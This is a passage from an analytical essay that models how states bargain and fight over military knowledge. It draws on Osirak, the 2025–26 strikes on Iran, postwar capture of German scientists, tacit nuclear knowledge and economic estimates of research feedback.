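A delay is worth more if something else, such as a new government or a treaty, might end the programme in the meantime. If the chance of this is 15 per cent in each of the three periods, the attack is worth about 0.55, just enough to justify attacking. But an attack may also make the rival more determined. Suppose that without an attack the rival has only an even chance of ever finishing the weapon, so the state expects to lose 0.5. If an attack delays the weapon by three periods but makes the rival certain to finish it, the expected loss rises to 0.729, and the state would do better not to attack, even if the attack itself caused it no losses.

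The same reasoning applies to a full-scale preventive war. In the earlier calculation, with δ = 0.9 and c = 1, a state that expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.5 fights if its present chance is above 0.56. That assumes the winner keeps the prize forever. Suppose instead that the winner keeps it for three periods, after which the loser has recovered and the two sides bargain again at even odds. Three periods of the whole prize are worth 2.71, so a war at even odds is worth V to each side, where

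**V = 0.5 × 2.71 − 1 + 0.729V.**

This makes V about 1.31, compared with 4 when victory is permanent. The declining state now fights only if its present chance of winning is above about 0.82, so knowledge that survives a defeat makes preventive war less likely in this example. It also weakens the declining state's threat to fight, which reduces that state's long-run share of the prize in peace from 40 per cent to about 13 per cent.

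### Striking earlier or fighting a bigger war

The limits of force can also make a state attack sooner. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival will build the weapon, and the state would lose 1 if it did. By attacking now, before the rival's engineers have learned how to build it, the state would lose 0.5 but end the threat for good. The attack would prevent an average loss of 0.7, for a net gain of 0.2.

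If a later attack would work just as well, the state should wait until it knows whether the threat is real. That plan is worth 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, ignoring the discount for the wait. But if the engineers learn in the meantime and a later attack would achieve only a three-period delay, the state loses its only worthwhile attack by waiting. It therefore attacks now, despite a 30 percent chance that the rival would never have built the weapon.

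The state may also choose a larger war. Suppose it could conquer the rival at a cost of 0.9 and close the programme permanently, for a net gain of 0.1. A limited attack that was just as final would be better, with a net gain of 0.5. But if the limited attack only delays the weapon by three periods, the state loses 0.229 by launching it, and conquest is the only use of force that leaves the state better off. If conquest also costs more than 1.0, the state doesn't fight at all. Bargaining over knowledge can therefore lead to fewer limited wars and more total ones than bargaining over land.

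Replacing the rival's government with one that does not want the weapon takes less effort than conquest. But it leaves the knowledge where it is, so the attacker has to hope that neither the new government nor the one after it will want the weapon.

Another option is to kill the scientists, which can seriously damage a programme that depends on the unwritten skill of a few people but does little to one with good records and many trained staff. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, reports that Israeli agents may have murdered three engineers, one Egyptian and two Iraqi, who worked for Iraq's nuclear programme. The programme continued, and Israel bombed its main reactor in June 1981.

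### Osirak

France had agreed in 1975 to supply the reactor, Osirak (or Osiraq). Iraq had wanted a different type, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France refused to sell it. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak in less than two minutes, before it began operating. No Israelis died. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years.

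Reiter doubts that the attack caused much delay, because he thinks the reactor would never have given Iraq a bomb. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of how much the reactor could produce varied widely.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 1.25 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | Under 8 months |

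Even on the highest estimate, Iraq would have had to hide the work from French technicians at the site and from international inspectors. Reiter notes that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and put him to work on a secret programme. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins, while it tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught Iraq to disguise and disperse its factories.

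By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the most able defender of the raid, argued that it had forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was much harder. He thought Iraq's continued lack of a bomb in 1991 showed that the raid had worked. Reiter replied that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had not solved several other bomb-design problems it would have faced on either route.

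Their disagreement is about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked, which nobody can observe. The programme's growth is also hard to attribute to the raid, because Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, which gave it another reason to want a bomb. Reiter himself reports, citing the Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza, that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, before the raid. But Hamza's reliability is disputed. Albright, who had written an article with him, came to think he exaggerated his experiences.

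Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb ten years later. In terms of the earlier calculation, the raid may have increased both the delay and the chance that Iraq would eventually succeed.

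The 1991 Gulf War then interrupted the programme, and years of inspections and sanctions followed. Supporters of the raid argue that Israel therefore needed only a delay. They may be right, but Israel could not have known in 1981 that Iraq would invade Kuwait nine years later and lose a war over it.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011) says that Iraq had wanted the reactor for know-how, not plutonium. If so, Israel struck before Iraq had learned much from the reactor, as the argument for attacking early recommends, but Iraqi scientists then learned other skills in secret.

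### Other attacks on nuclear programmes

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 and found that those in peacetime delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb. At that early stage, governments have the weakest legal case for using force and know the least about whether the threat is real.

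The evidence is thin, however. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes, those on Iraq and Syria. Each target was concentrated in one place, and Israel probably chose to attack partly because it expected to succeed. Programmes that look too difficult to destroy may never be attacked, so the average result probably overstates how effective force would be against a typical target.

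Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of force depends on how much the target already knows. A state that has barely begun a nuclear program may decide that starting again is not worth it, and may struggle to find a new supplier. A state that can already produce its own nuclear fuel needs less time to rebuild and has more reason to finish the weapon quickly. For states in between, the results are mixed. This is a hypothesis based on a handful of cases, but it is consistent with the argument that force becomes less useful as a rival learns.

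Some attacks target a material rather than a skill. In 1942–43 Norwegian resistance fighters, with Allied support, attacked a plant in occupied Norway to keep its heavy water from reaching Germany's nuclear programme. German physicists still knew what they wanted to do with the heavy water, but they had no other source. Chadefaux described this kind of situation when he argued that a state can remain weak despite its knowledge if it lacks something physical.

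*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps's study of cases from 1941 to 2000, found that neither the danger of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attacks on nuclear programs. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. In the model, that means a larger L, which makes even a short delay more valuable.

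### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread its nuclear programme over many sites, probably had secret ones, and had enough skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly.

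Israel, joined by the United States, began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and also hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The first campaign had clearly not settled the dispute, but the attackers had other quarrels with Iran, so it is hard to say how much the nuclear programme contributed to the second war.

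Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Estimates of what survived therefore rely on old inspections, intelligence and expert opinion.

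| Part of the programme | What was known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three enrichment plants operating in June 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged |
| A further enrichment plant at Isfahan | Location and condition unknown |
| Highly enriched uranium | Amount and location unknown |
| Centrifuges and expertise | Former security officials say Iran still has both |

The enrichment plant at Isfahan is an awkward case for the attackers. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

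The IAEA's last estimate of the uranium stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing started, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed much of the most highly enriched material was in tunnels at Isfahan. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have enough uranium for up to 10 bombs if it were processed further.

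Nobody outside Iran can say how long the strikes will delay its nuclear programme. In *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), the Israeli analyst Ephraim Asculai told Cohen that the strikes had set the programme back significantly but that Iran still had the resources to rebuild it. Former intelligence and security officials quoted in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) disagreed about whether military pressure or diplomacy would better stop Iran.

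Grossi has taken a firmer view, saying in an interview for The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* (2026) that force could not completely destroy Iran's nuclear programme because "you cannot unlearn what you have learned". He also recalled Iranian officials and scientists he had dealt with who had since died in air strikes and assassinations. Their deaths must have deprived Iran of some expertise, but no public evidence shows how much.

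Western governments worry most about the missing uranium in Iran's nuclear programme, a physical material that an army could seize or destroy if it could find and reach it. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that a Pentagon agency has hurried to test bombs that may reach deeper than those dropped on Iran's two main enrichment sites. If Iran lost all its enriched uranium, its engineers would still know how to make more, but they would need new plants and much more time. How long an attack delays Iran depends on both the knowledge and the materials that survive.

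The war may also have increased Iran's desire for a bomb. The Economist quotes unnamed diplomats and experts who see more reasons for Iran to seek one, perhaps through a smaller and more secret programme. Iraq did much the same after 1981, but it is too early to know whether Iran will.

### Capturing the people who know

An army can take away people who have knowledge, though it cannot remove the knowledge from their heads. After Germany's defeat in 1945, the United States recruited more than 1,500 German scientists, engineers and technicians through Operation Paperclip. They included Wernher von Braun and many of the engineers who had built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 German specialists east with their families, mostly without giving them a choice.

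Skilled people, like land, are a rival good, because one side's having them keeps the other from using them. The United States and the Soviet Union were becoming rivals, and each had a reason to take the German scientists simply to keep them from the other. Suppose each side has 3 units of capability, the scientists would add 1, and a side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total. The side that gets the scientists has a 4/7, or 57 per cent, chance of winning, and the other has 43 per cent. Capturing them instead of leaving them to the rival is therefore worth 14 percentage points, twice the 7 points they would be worth if the rival had no chance of getting them.

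A victor can learn what its captives know and keep that knowledge after releasing them. German specialists helped Soviet engineers reproduce the V-2, and the Soviet Union sent the Germans home in the 1950s, after its own engineers had learned the work.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist captured by Soviet forces, helped develop a simple and efficient gas centrifuge. The Soviet Union released him in 1956, and he then reconstructed the centrifuge in the United States, giving a rival knowledge that the Soviet Union had paid for.

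The removals weakened Germany but did not strip it of technical knowledge, because most of its engineers stayed, and so did its universities and technical books. Allied occupation and later limits on German weapons probably did more to keep Germany from building missiles than the loss of von Braun's team. The Allies had to win a total war before they could do any of this, which fits the earlier point that limited force may not be enough against knowledge.

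### Can a skill be lost?

Knowledge may also disappear if nobody uses it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their unwritten skill would die with them. A government that later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of that skill instead of copying an old bomb.

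Their best evidence comes from the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first bombs. Its founders expected the design work to be easy once they had the uranium and plutonium. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes how one apparently simple practical task after another turned into a research project.

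Copying the American atomic bomb was not much easier than developing it. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

After half a century of experience, designers had still not reduced nuclear weapons design to a set of instructions. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even their best computer programs left out major parts of the physics, and that they needed nuclear tests to check the programs. In 1995 the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as they retired.

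One objection is that a state can be dangerous without this level of skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly, and that South Africa to some extent did so. A crude bomb is much less effective than a modern one, but it could still greatly change p against a neighbour without one.

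The Soviet comparison is also weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war, which accounts for an unknown part of the four years. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many things a nuclear programme needs, including processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge project. A shortage of any of these can slow a programme and look like a shortage of skill.

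Reinventing something is also easier than inventing it. Los Alamos worked for more than a year on a plutonium bomb design that it abandoned in July 1944, and a later team could avoid that mistake by reading published histories. It would also know from the start that a bomb is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, so a state would not have to start from nothing.

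Even if they are right, the loss is slow. A declining state that fears what its rival will be able to do next year gains nothing from the eventual retirement of the rival's designers. Fading skill matters more after a programme has closed. A state that bombs its rival's laboratories and then leaves may face the same engineers again in three years, but if inspections and sanctions keep the laboratories closed for twenty, many of those engineers will have retired or moved to other work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023), a study of how to make disarmament last, covers the erosion of tacit knowledge along with the dismantling of materials and institutions.

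If every nuclear power disarmed and let its skills fade, the first to rearm would gain a greater advantage than a new nuclear state does today, because nobody else would have a bomb. Each would therefore have a strong reason to cheat. But rearming would take longer because they would have to relearn those skills, so the others would have more time to notice and respond. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail.

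## Knowledge grows through further research

A state's knowledge can grow through its own research, although the examples so far have mostly treated it as fixed unless another state shared more. A weapons laboratory keeps adding to its skills until it closes, after which it gradually loses them. Both sides go on doing research, and what they already know affects how much they find. Depending on the strength of this effect, a lead may shrink without any transfer or grow until the other side can't compete.

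### The research equation

Economists who study growth describe this with an equation. If A is a state's stock of knowledge and k is its research effort, the state adds to its knowledge at a rate of

**kA^φ per period.**

The exponent φ measures the strength of research feedback. If φ is 0, a state that knows twice as much makes discoveries no faster. If φ is 0.5, knowing twice as much raises the rate of discovery by 41 per cent. At 1 the rate doubles, and at 1.5 it nearly triples. Feedback can also be negative, meaning past discoveries make new ones harder to find, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy ones.

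In his 1990 growth model, Romer assumed that φ is 1, partly because this made the mathematics easier. He considered it an open question whether research opportunities would run out. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing by the same percentage every year, and hiring more of them makes growth permanently faster. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones argued that the history of industrialised economies contradicts this last prediction. In his version, φ is below 1, so steady growth takes more and more researchers.

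### What happens to a lead

Suppose a leader starts with 2 units of knowledge and a laggard with 1. Both have k = 0.1, and neither learns from the other for ten periods. As before, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' total capability, so the leader's chance starts at 0.67.

| Feedback, φ | Leader's knowledge | Laggard's knowledge | Ratio | Leader's chance of winning |
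|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.66 | 2.25 | 1.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 23.3 | 4 | 5.83 | 0.85 |

In the first row, φ is 0.5, so the square root of A rises by 0.05 in every period. The leader's root rises from 1.41 to 1.91 and the laggard's from 1 to 1.5, and squaring these gives the figures in the table. If the leader had shared everything at the start, its chance would have been 0.5 throughout, for any value of φ.

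In each case the laggard follows the leader's path with a fixed delay, equal to the time it needs to reach the leader's starting point. The delay is 8.3 periods when φ is 0.5 and 5.9 periods when φ is 1.5. But the leader's knowledge grows by a much larger proportion during the delay when feedback is strong than when it is weak.

So φ determines which side is declining and has reason to fear the future. That side is the leader when φ is below 1 and the laggard when φ is above 1, even though the laggard's own learning speeds up every year.

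### Weak feedback

When feedback is weak, a leader that refuses to share knowledge still loses most of its advantage. With φ at 0.5, its chance of winning falls to 0.62 after ten periods, 0.58 after 30 and 0.53 after 100. Sharing everything at the start would immediately lower that chance to 0.5. Compared with refusing to share, this is a loss of 17 percentage points at first but only 3 after 100 periods, because the rival would mostly have caught up anyway.

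The lasting differences come from research effort. If φ is below 1, each side's starting knowledge matters less and less, and the ratio between them approaches

**(k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−φ)).**

With φ at 0.5, a state that does twice as much research as its opponent ends up with four times the knowledge and a 0.8 chance of winning, no matter who started ahead. A leader that worries about the distant future should therefore care less about which designs its opponent has and more about how many researchers its opponent employs. The two sides could also bargain over research budgets, since a research budget is a rival good and a government can cut it.

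### Strong feedback

Now suppose φ is 1.5 and research is so fast that all ten periods of it happen before the two states can bargain again. The laggard's chance of winning drops from 0.33 to 0.15 in one step. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the left-hand side of the inequality for preventive war is 0.20, well above the threshold of 0.11, so the laggard fights. If φ is 0.5 instead, the leader is the declining state, and the left-hand side is 0.109, just too low for war.

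The leader can prevent this war by sharing part of what it knows. The laggard will accept peace if it expects its chance of winning in the next period to be at least 0.248. If a gift takes a period to make the recipient stronger, as land does in Fearon's model, the leader has to raise the laggard from 1 unit of knowledge to about 1.35 before the research begins, which closes roughly a third of the gap between them. Sharing can't raise the laggard beyond parity. That limit made sharing useless for reassuring a leader who was about to be overtaken, but it doesn't matter here because the laggard never had more than an even chance. The laggard also doesn't have to trust the leader afterwards, because the leader can't take the knowledge back.

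Further research makes sharing riskier for a leader under pressure to do so. Without research, a leader that gave away all its knowledge could fall no lower than parity, provided the two sides were otherwise equal. Research weakens that protection if the laggard works even slightly harder, for example if its k is 0.12 and the leader's is still 0.1.

| Feedback, φ | Leader's chance after ten periods if it shares nothing | If it shares everything at the start |
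|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

When feedback is strong and a transfer gives both sides the same starting knowledge, a recipient that puts a fifth more effort into research ends up with a nearly four-to-one advantage. Without the transfer, the same effort would have left the recipient far behind.

### Small leads and small gifts

Strong feedback also makes small differences important. Suppose φ is 1.5, both states again have k = 0.1, and the leader is only a tenth ahead.

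| Period | Leader's knowledge | Laggard's knowledge | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 24 | 16 | 0.40 |
| 17 | 93 | 44 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 350 | 100 | 0.22 |

For the first ten periods almost nothing seems to happen. Sharing a tenth of a unit at the start would have kept the two sides level forever. By period 17 the leader would have to share 49 units to achieve the same thing. (Soon after period 19 the leader's knowledge would become infinite. No real stock of knowledge can do that, so φ would have to fall at some point, but a war could come first.)

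This weakens the case for gradual concessions. In Fearon's model, losing a slice of land does the threatened state little harm, but here a gift of a tenth of a unit of knowledge lowers the leader's chance in period 18 from 0.78 to 0.5. Fearon expected a change like that only at a river or a mountain pass. Half the gift would leave the leader at 0.67, so the drop isn't a true jump, and small steps might still work if the two sides could divide knowledge finely enough. But half a discovery may be useless, and a design that looks minor when it changes hands may have a very large effect later.

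How much this worries a government depends on its patience. With δ at 0.9, a loss 18 periods away counts 15 per cent as much as the same loss today, and with δ at 0.99 it counts 83 per cent as much. An impatient government may give away a decisive advantage because the consequences are too distant to influence it.

### Slow shifts and late wars

The table of small leads also shows why looking at one period at a time can be misleading. Under the inequality for preventive war, the laggard has no reason to fight in any of the first 16 periods. It does in period 17, because its chance is about to fall from 0.32 to 0.22 in one step, but the process that leads to war began 17 periods earlier.

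Krainin (2015) studied shifts of this kind in a bargaining model and derived a condition sufficient for war. The condition implies that relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they last long enough, and that war may come only after some delay. Krainin presents this as a link between the commitment problem and power transition theory, which is older and explains major wars by long-term changes in national strength.

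A simple calculation shows how a slow shift can have this effect. Suppose the whole stream of prizes is worth 10, war costs each side 1, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.42 and then to 0.25. Powell's condition, which allows for any division of the savings from peace, compares one period with the next. War now is worth 5 to the declining state. War in the next period would be worth 4.8 to the rising state, or 4.32 when discounted to today. The sum is 9.32, which is less than 10, so a deal looks possible. The second drop, from 0.42 to 0.25, also meets the condition.

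But the rising state can also wait two periods. War will then be worth 6.5 to it, which is worth 5.27 today. The declining state can get 5 by fighting now. These add up to more than 10, so no division of the prize can give both sides what they could take by force. The declining state therefore fights, although neither step alone was large enough to make war unavoidable.

Slowing the shift still helps, because both sides discount what happens later. If the same fall to 0.25 took three periods, the two amounts would add up to about 9.7 and a deal would be possible. Very patient states would need a far slower fall. With δ at 0.99 and each side's loss from war again equal to a tenth of the whole stream, even a fall spread over 26 periods would be too fast.

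As shown earlier, two small steps can keep the peace where one large step causes war, but only if the total shift is moderate, as in the fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Research can keep moving power in the same direction for decades. Low absorptive capacity slows the shift, but in that case it may only postpone the danger of war.

### Gifts that age

Research also makes old knowledge less valuable. Suppose φ is 1 and the leader shares everything with a recipient that has no researchers. The recipient goes from 1 unit to 2 and stays there while the leader's knowledge keeps growing. At first the gift lowers the leader's chance of winning by 17 percentage points. After 10 periods the difference is 11 points, after 20 it is 6, and after 30 it is 2. If the recipient did as much research as the leader, the difference would stay at 17 points.

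Some knowledge becomes outdated very quickly. According to estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training method that was the best two years ago needs about nine times as much computing as the best one today. An atomic bomb design becomes outdated much more slowly, because a 1945 bomb would still destroy a city. The value of p depends on whether the other side's later discoveries make the old design less useful in a war between them.

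A giver that cannot recall knowledge still keeps some leverage if the knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the drawings in the earlier example, worth 1 a year to the recipient, lose 20 per cent of their value each year unless the giver sends improvements. If the recipient breaks its promise not to build the weapon, it loses improvements worth about 6.4 today. It would lose 9 if the giver had lent it machines and could take them back, so ageing provides roughly 70 per cent of the protection that recall would.

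Sharing knowledge preserves the giver's influence only if the giver continues to make discoveries that the recipient can't make itself. The more the recipient's engineers learn from the designs they receive, the less they need the next ones. A giver that wants to keep some influence is therefore better off sharing finished designs than teaching the recipient how to improve them.

### Estimates of research feedback

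Most of the evidence on φ comes from economists who compare how fast something improves with how many people work on improving it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort was rising across industries, products and firms while each researcher achieved less.

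Economists often express such results as β, which equals 1 − φ and measures how quickly percentage improvements become harder to achieve. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, while research productivity (the growth rate divided by the number of researchers) fell by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2, so φ is 0.8. The 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues contains a range of such estimates.

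| What improved | β | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (two measures) | 4.5 and 7.2 | −3.5 and −6.2 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 (two measures) | −0.9 and 2.5 | 1.9 and −1.5 |
| Sales of US listed companies over three decades | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Density of computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Only one cotton series gives a value of φ above 1, and the other cotton series contradicts it. If knowledge relevant to war behaves like knowledge about corn or chips, leads tend to shrink when both sides make the same effort. But φ varies widely between fields. Under the long-run formula, a state that does twice as much research as its rival ends up with only 23 per cent more knowledge if φ is −2.4, but 32 times as much if φ is 0.8.

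The values for software are fairly close to the one for chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a β of 0.32, which makes φ 0.68. Its uncertainty range for β is roughly tenfold. If that range is centred on 0.32, φ could be from about 0 to 0.9.

The model also assumes that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling spending on software research speeds up discovery by only about 32 per cent. A government that wanted to double the pace would have to spend nearly six times as much. This makes a sprint by a rising state expensive, which should reassure its rivals a little. However, the evidence is mainly useful for estimating duplication and β in combination. If duplication were less serious, the same data would imply a higher β and a lower φ.

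### Why the estimates may mislead

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the methods behind these figures and found serious problems with both sides of the comparison. Researchers often can't tell whose work to count as input. For a chess program, they could count the few people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a new field the first group may grow much faster than the second. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because they couldn't tell which research on generators and bulbs to include. Erdil and colleagues add that in many cases no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than a model that leaves research effort out.

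The other problem is how to measure knowledge. A writer in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why Bloom and colleagues should use steady percentage growth as the benchmark. The complaint is reasonable for a study of living standards, but percentage growth is closer to the right measure for war, because a state's chance of winning depends on how its capability compares with its rival's. Still, nobody knows how crop yields or chip density translate into military power. If each doubling of chip density added only a fixed amount to a missile's accuracy, a field with φ close to 1 would behave, in military terms, like one with φ close to 0.

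Most of these figures also don't describe two countries that work separately. Jones (2021) warns in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* against applying the equation to single countries, since Luxembourg and Singapore don't grow only through the ideas of their own researchers. A laggard that can draw on the world's knowledge will catch up faster than the examples above suggest.

Feedback may also vary over time. Bloom and colleagues found that research on two kinds of cancer measure became much more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined. Progress in the chess program Stockfish jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. A state that estimated φ from the years before such a change would have badly mispredicted later progress.

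This uncertainty can itself be dangerous. If the leader thinks φ is 0.5 and the laggard thinks it is 1.5, each expects to become weaker and has some reason to fight early. If they agreed about the future, they couldn't both expect to become weaker, because one state's loss of power is the other's gain. The two governments may have the same information about each other's laboratories and still disagree about what research will produce.

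### When knowledge pays for more research

The estimates hold research effort constant, but a state that learns more can often afford more research. Cunningham and colleagues show how to add this to the equation. Let λ be the percentage by which discovery speeds up when research effort rises by 1 per cent, and let e be the percentage by which effort rises when knowledge rises by 1 per cent. Total feedback is then

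**φ + λe.**

A lead widens if this sum exceeds 1, which can happen even when φ is well below 1. With the values for software in *GATE* (φ = 0.68, λ = 0.4), e has to exceed 0.8. For chips, an e of just over 0.2 is enough if λ is 1. For the US economy as a whole, e would have to exceed 3.4, which is very hard to imagine. Strong feedback is therefore most likely in a field where discoveries are fairly easy to make and quickly provide money or tools for further research.

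Cunningham and colleagues developed their version to study AI that speeds up AI research. They roughly estimated that the feedback was still below the threshold in September 2026 but rising. Their review of the historical evidence agrees with Bloom's that φ alone has been below 1, from agriculture to semiconductors.

They also explain why strong feedback may not last. Suppose a process has two stages that take an hour each, and new discoveries speed up only the second. Making that stage ten times faster cuts the total from 2 hours to 1.1, but even making it a hundred times faster leaves the total slightly above an hour. Progress is rapid at first and then stalls until someone improves the other stage. Some techniques also have a natural limit, since a process that is already 50 per cent efficient can at most double its efficiency.

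A temporary spurt can still cause a war. If the leader will be much stronger for five years and then lose its advantage, it can use that time to demand a new settlement. A laggard that expects this may fight before the spurt begins, but a laggard that expects the leader to leave it alone does better to wait.

### Do land, people and factories grow too?

Population, like knowledge, is a source of power that grows, whereas a country's territory is more or less fixed unless it takes land from someone else. Populations grow in proportion to their size. Jones argues that this is built into biology, because cells divide and one becomes two, then four, then eight. In the research equation, this corresponds to a φ of 1. If two countries have the same birth and death rates and one has twice as many people, it will continue to have twice as many.

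Industry grows because its owners use part of its output to expand it. Jones sees no similar reason why growth in physical capital should be exactly proportional to its size. If each additional machine adds less to output than the last, φ is below 1 and a country with few factories can catch up. If large industries attract more investment than small ones, the leading country may get further ahead. States feared this kind of growth long before governments paid for large research laboratories. Before 1914, for example, German leaders feared Russia's growth.

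So research feedback differs from other growth in degree, and available estimates suggest it is usually weaker than population growth. It may still be harder to plan for. A rival can count most of the soldiers a country will have in fifteen years, because they are already alive, but it can't count future discoveries.

Only knowledge combines growth with the giver's ability to keep what it shares. A country that cedes a province with a growing industry loses the factories and whatever they would have paid for later. Suppose the leader in the first example cedes one of its two units instead of sharing it, leaving it with 1 unit against 2. With φ at 1.5, its chance of winning falls to 0.33 at once and to 0.15 after ten periods. If it shares the unit and both sides do the same amount of research, its chance stays at 0.5. The advantage of sharing over ceding grows from 17 percentage points to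 35, so strong feedback makes it more important for a state to know whether it is ceding something or sharing it.

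## Knowledge spreads without consent and out of sight

A leading state can lose its advantage even if it shares nothing and its rival does little research. A state knows the same day when an army takes one of its provinces, but it may not notice for years that a spy has copied a weapon design, because the original is still in the safe. The rival may also get the design from a third state or work it out independently.

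Independent discovery is easier when both sides start from the same published science. American, German and Soviet physicists published major results on nuclear fission in open journals early in the race for the bomb (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*). American scientists began concealing their results only around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable.

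### What an expected leak does to the price

Suppose a design is worth 1 a year to a rival, and δ is 0.9. If the rival can get it only from the holder, it will pay up to 10. But if it has some chance λ of getting the design elsewhere each year, buying now only gains it the years until then, and the most it will pay is

**1/[1 − δ(1 − λ)].**

This is about 3.6 if λ is 20 per cent and 1.8 if λ is 50 per cent.

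The holder also has less to lose by selling, because its monopoly would have ended anyway. If it loses 0.5 a year once the rival has the design, it must receive at least 5 to sell a secret it could keep forever, but only 1.8 if λ is 20 per cent. A leak that both sides expect therefore lowers the price but does not prevent the sale.

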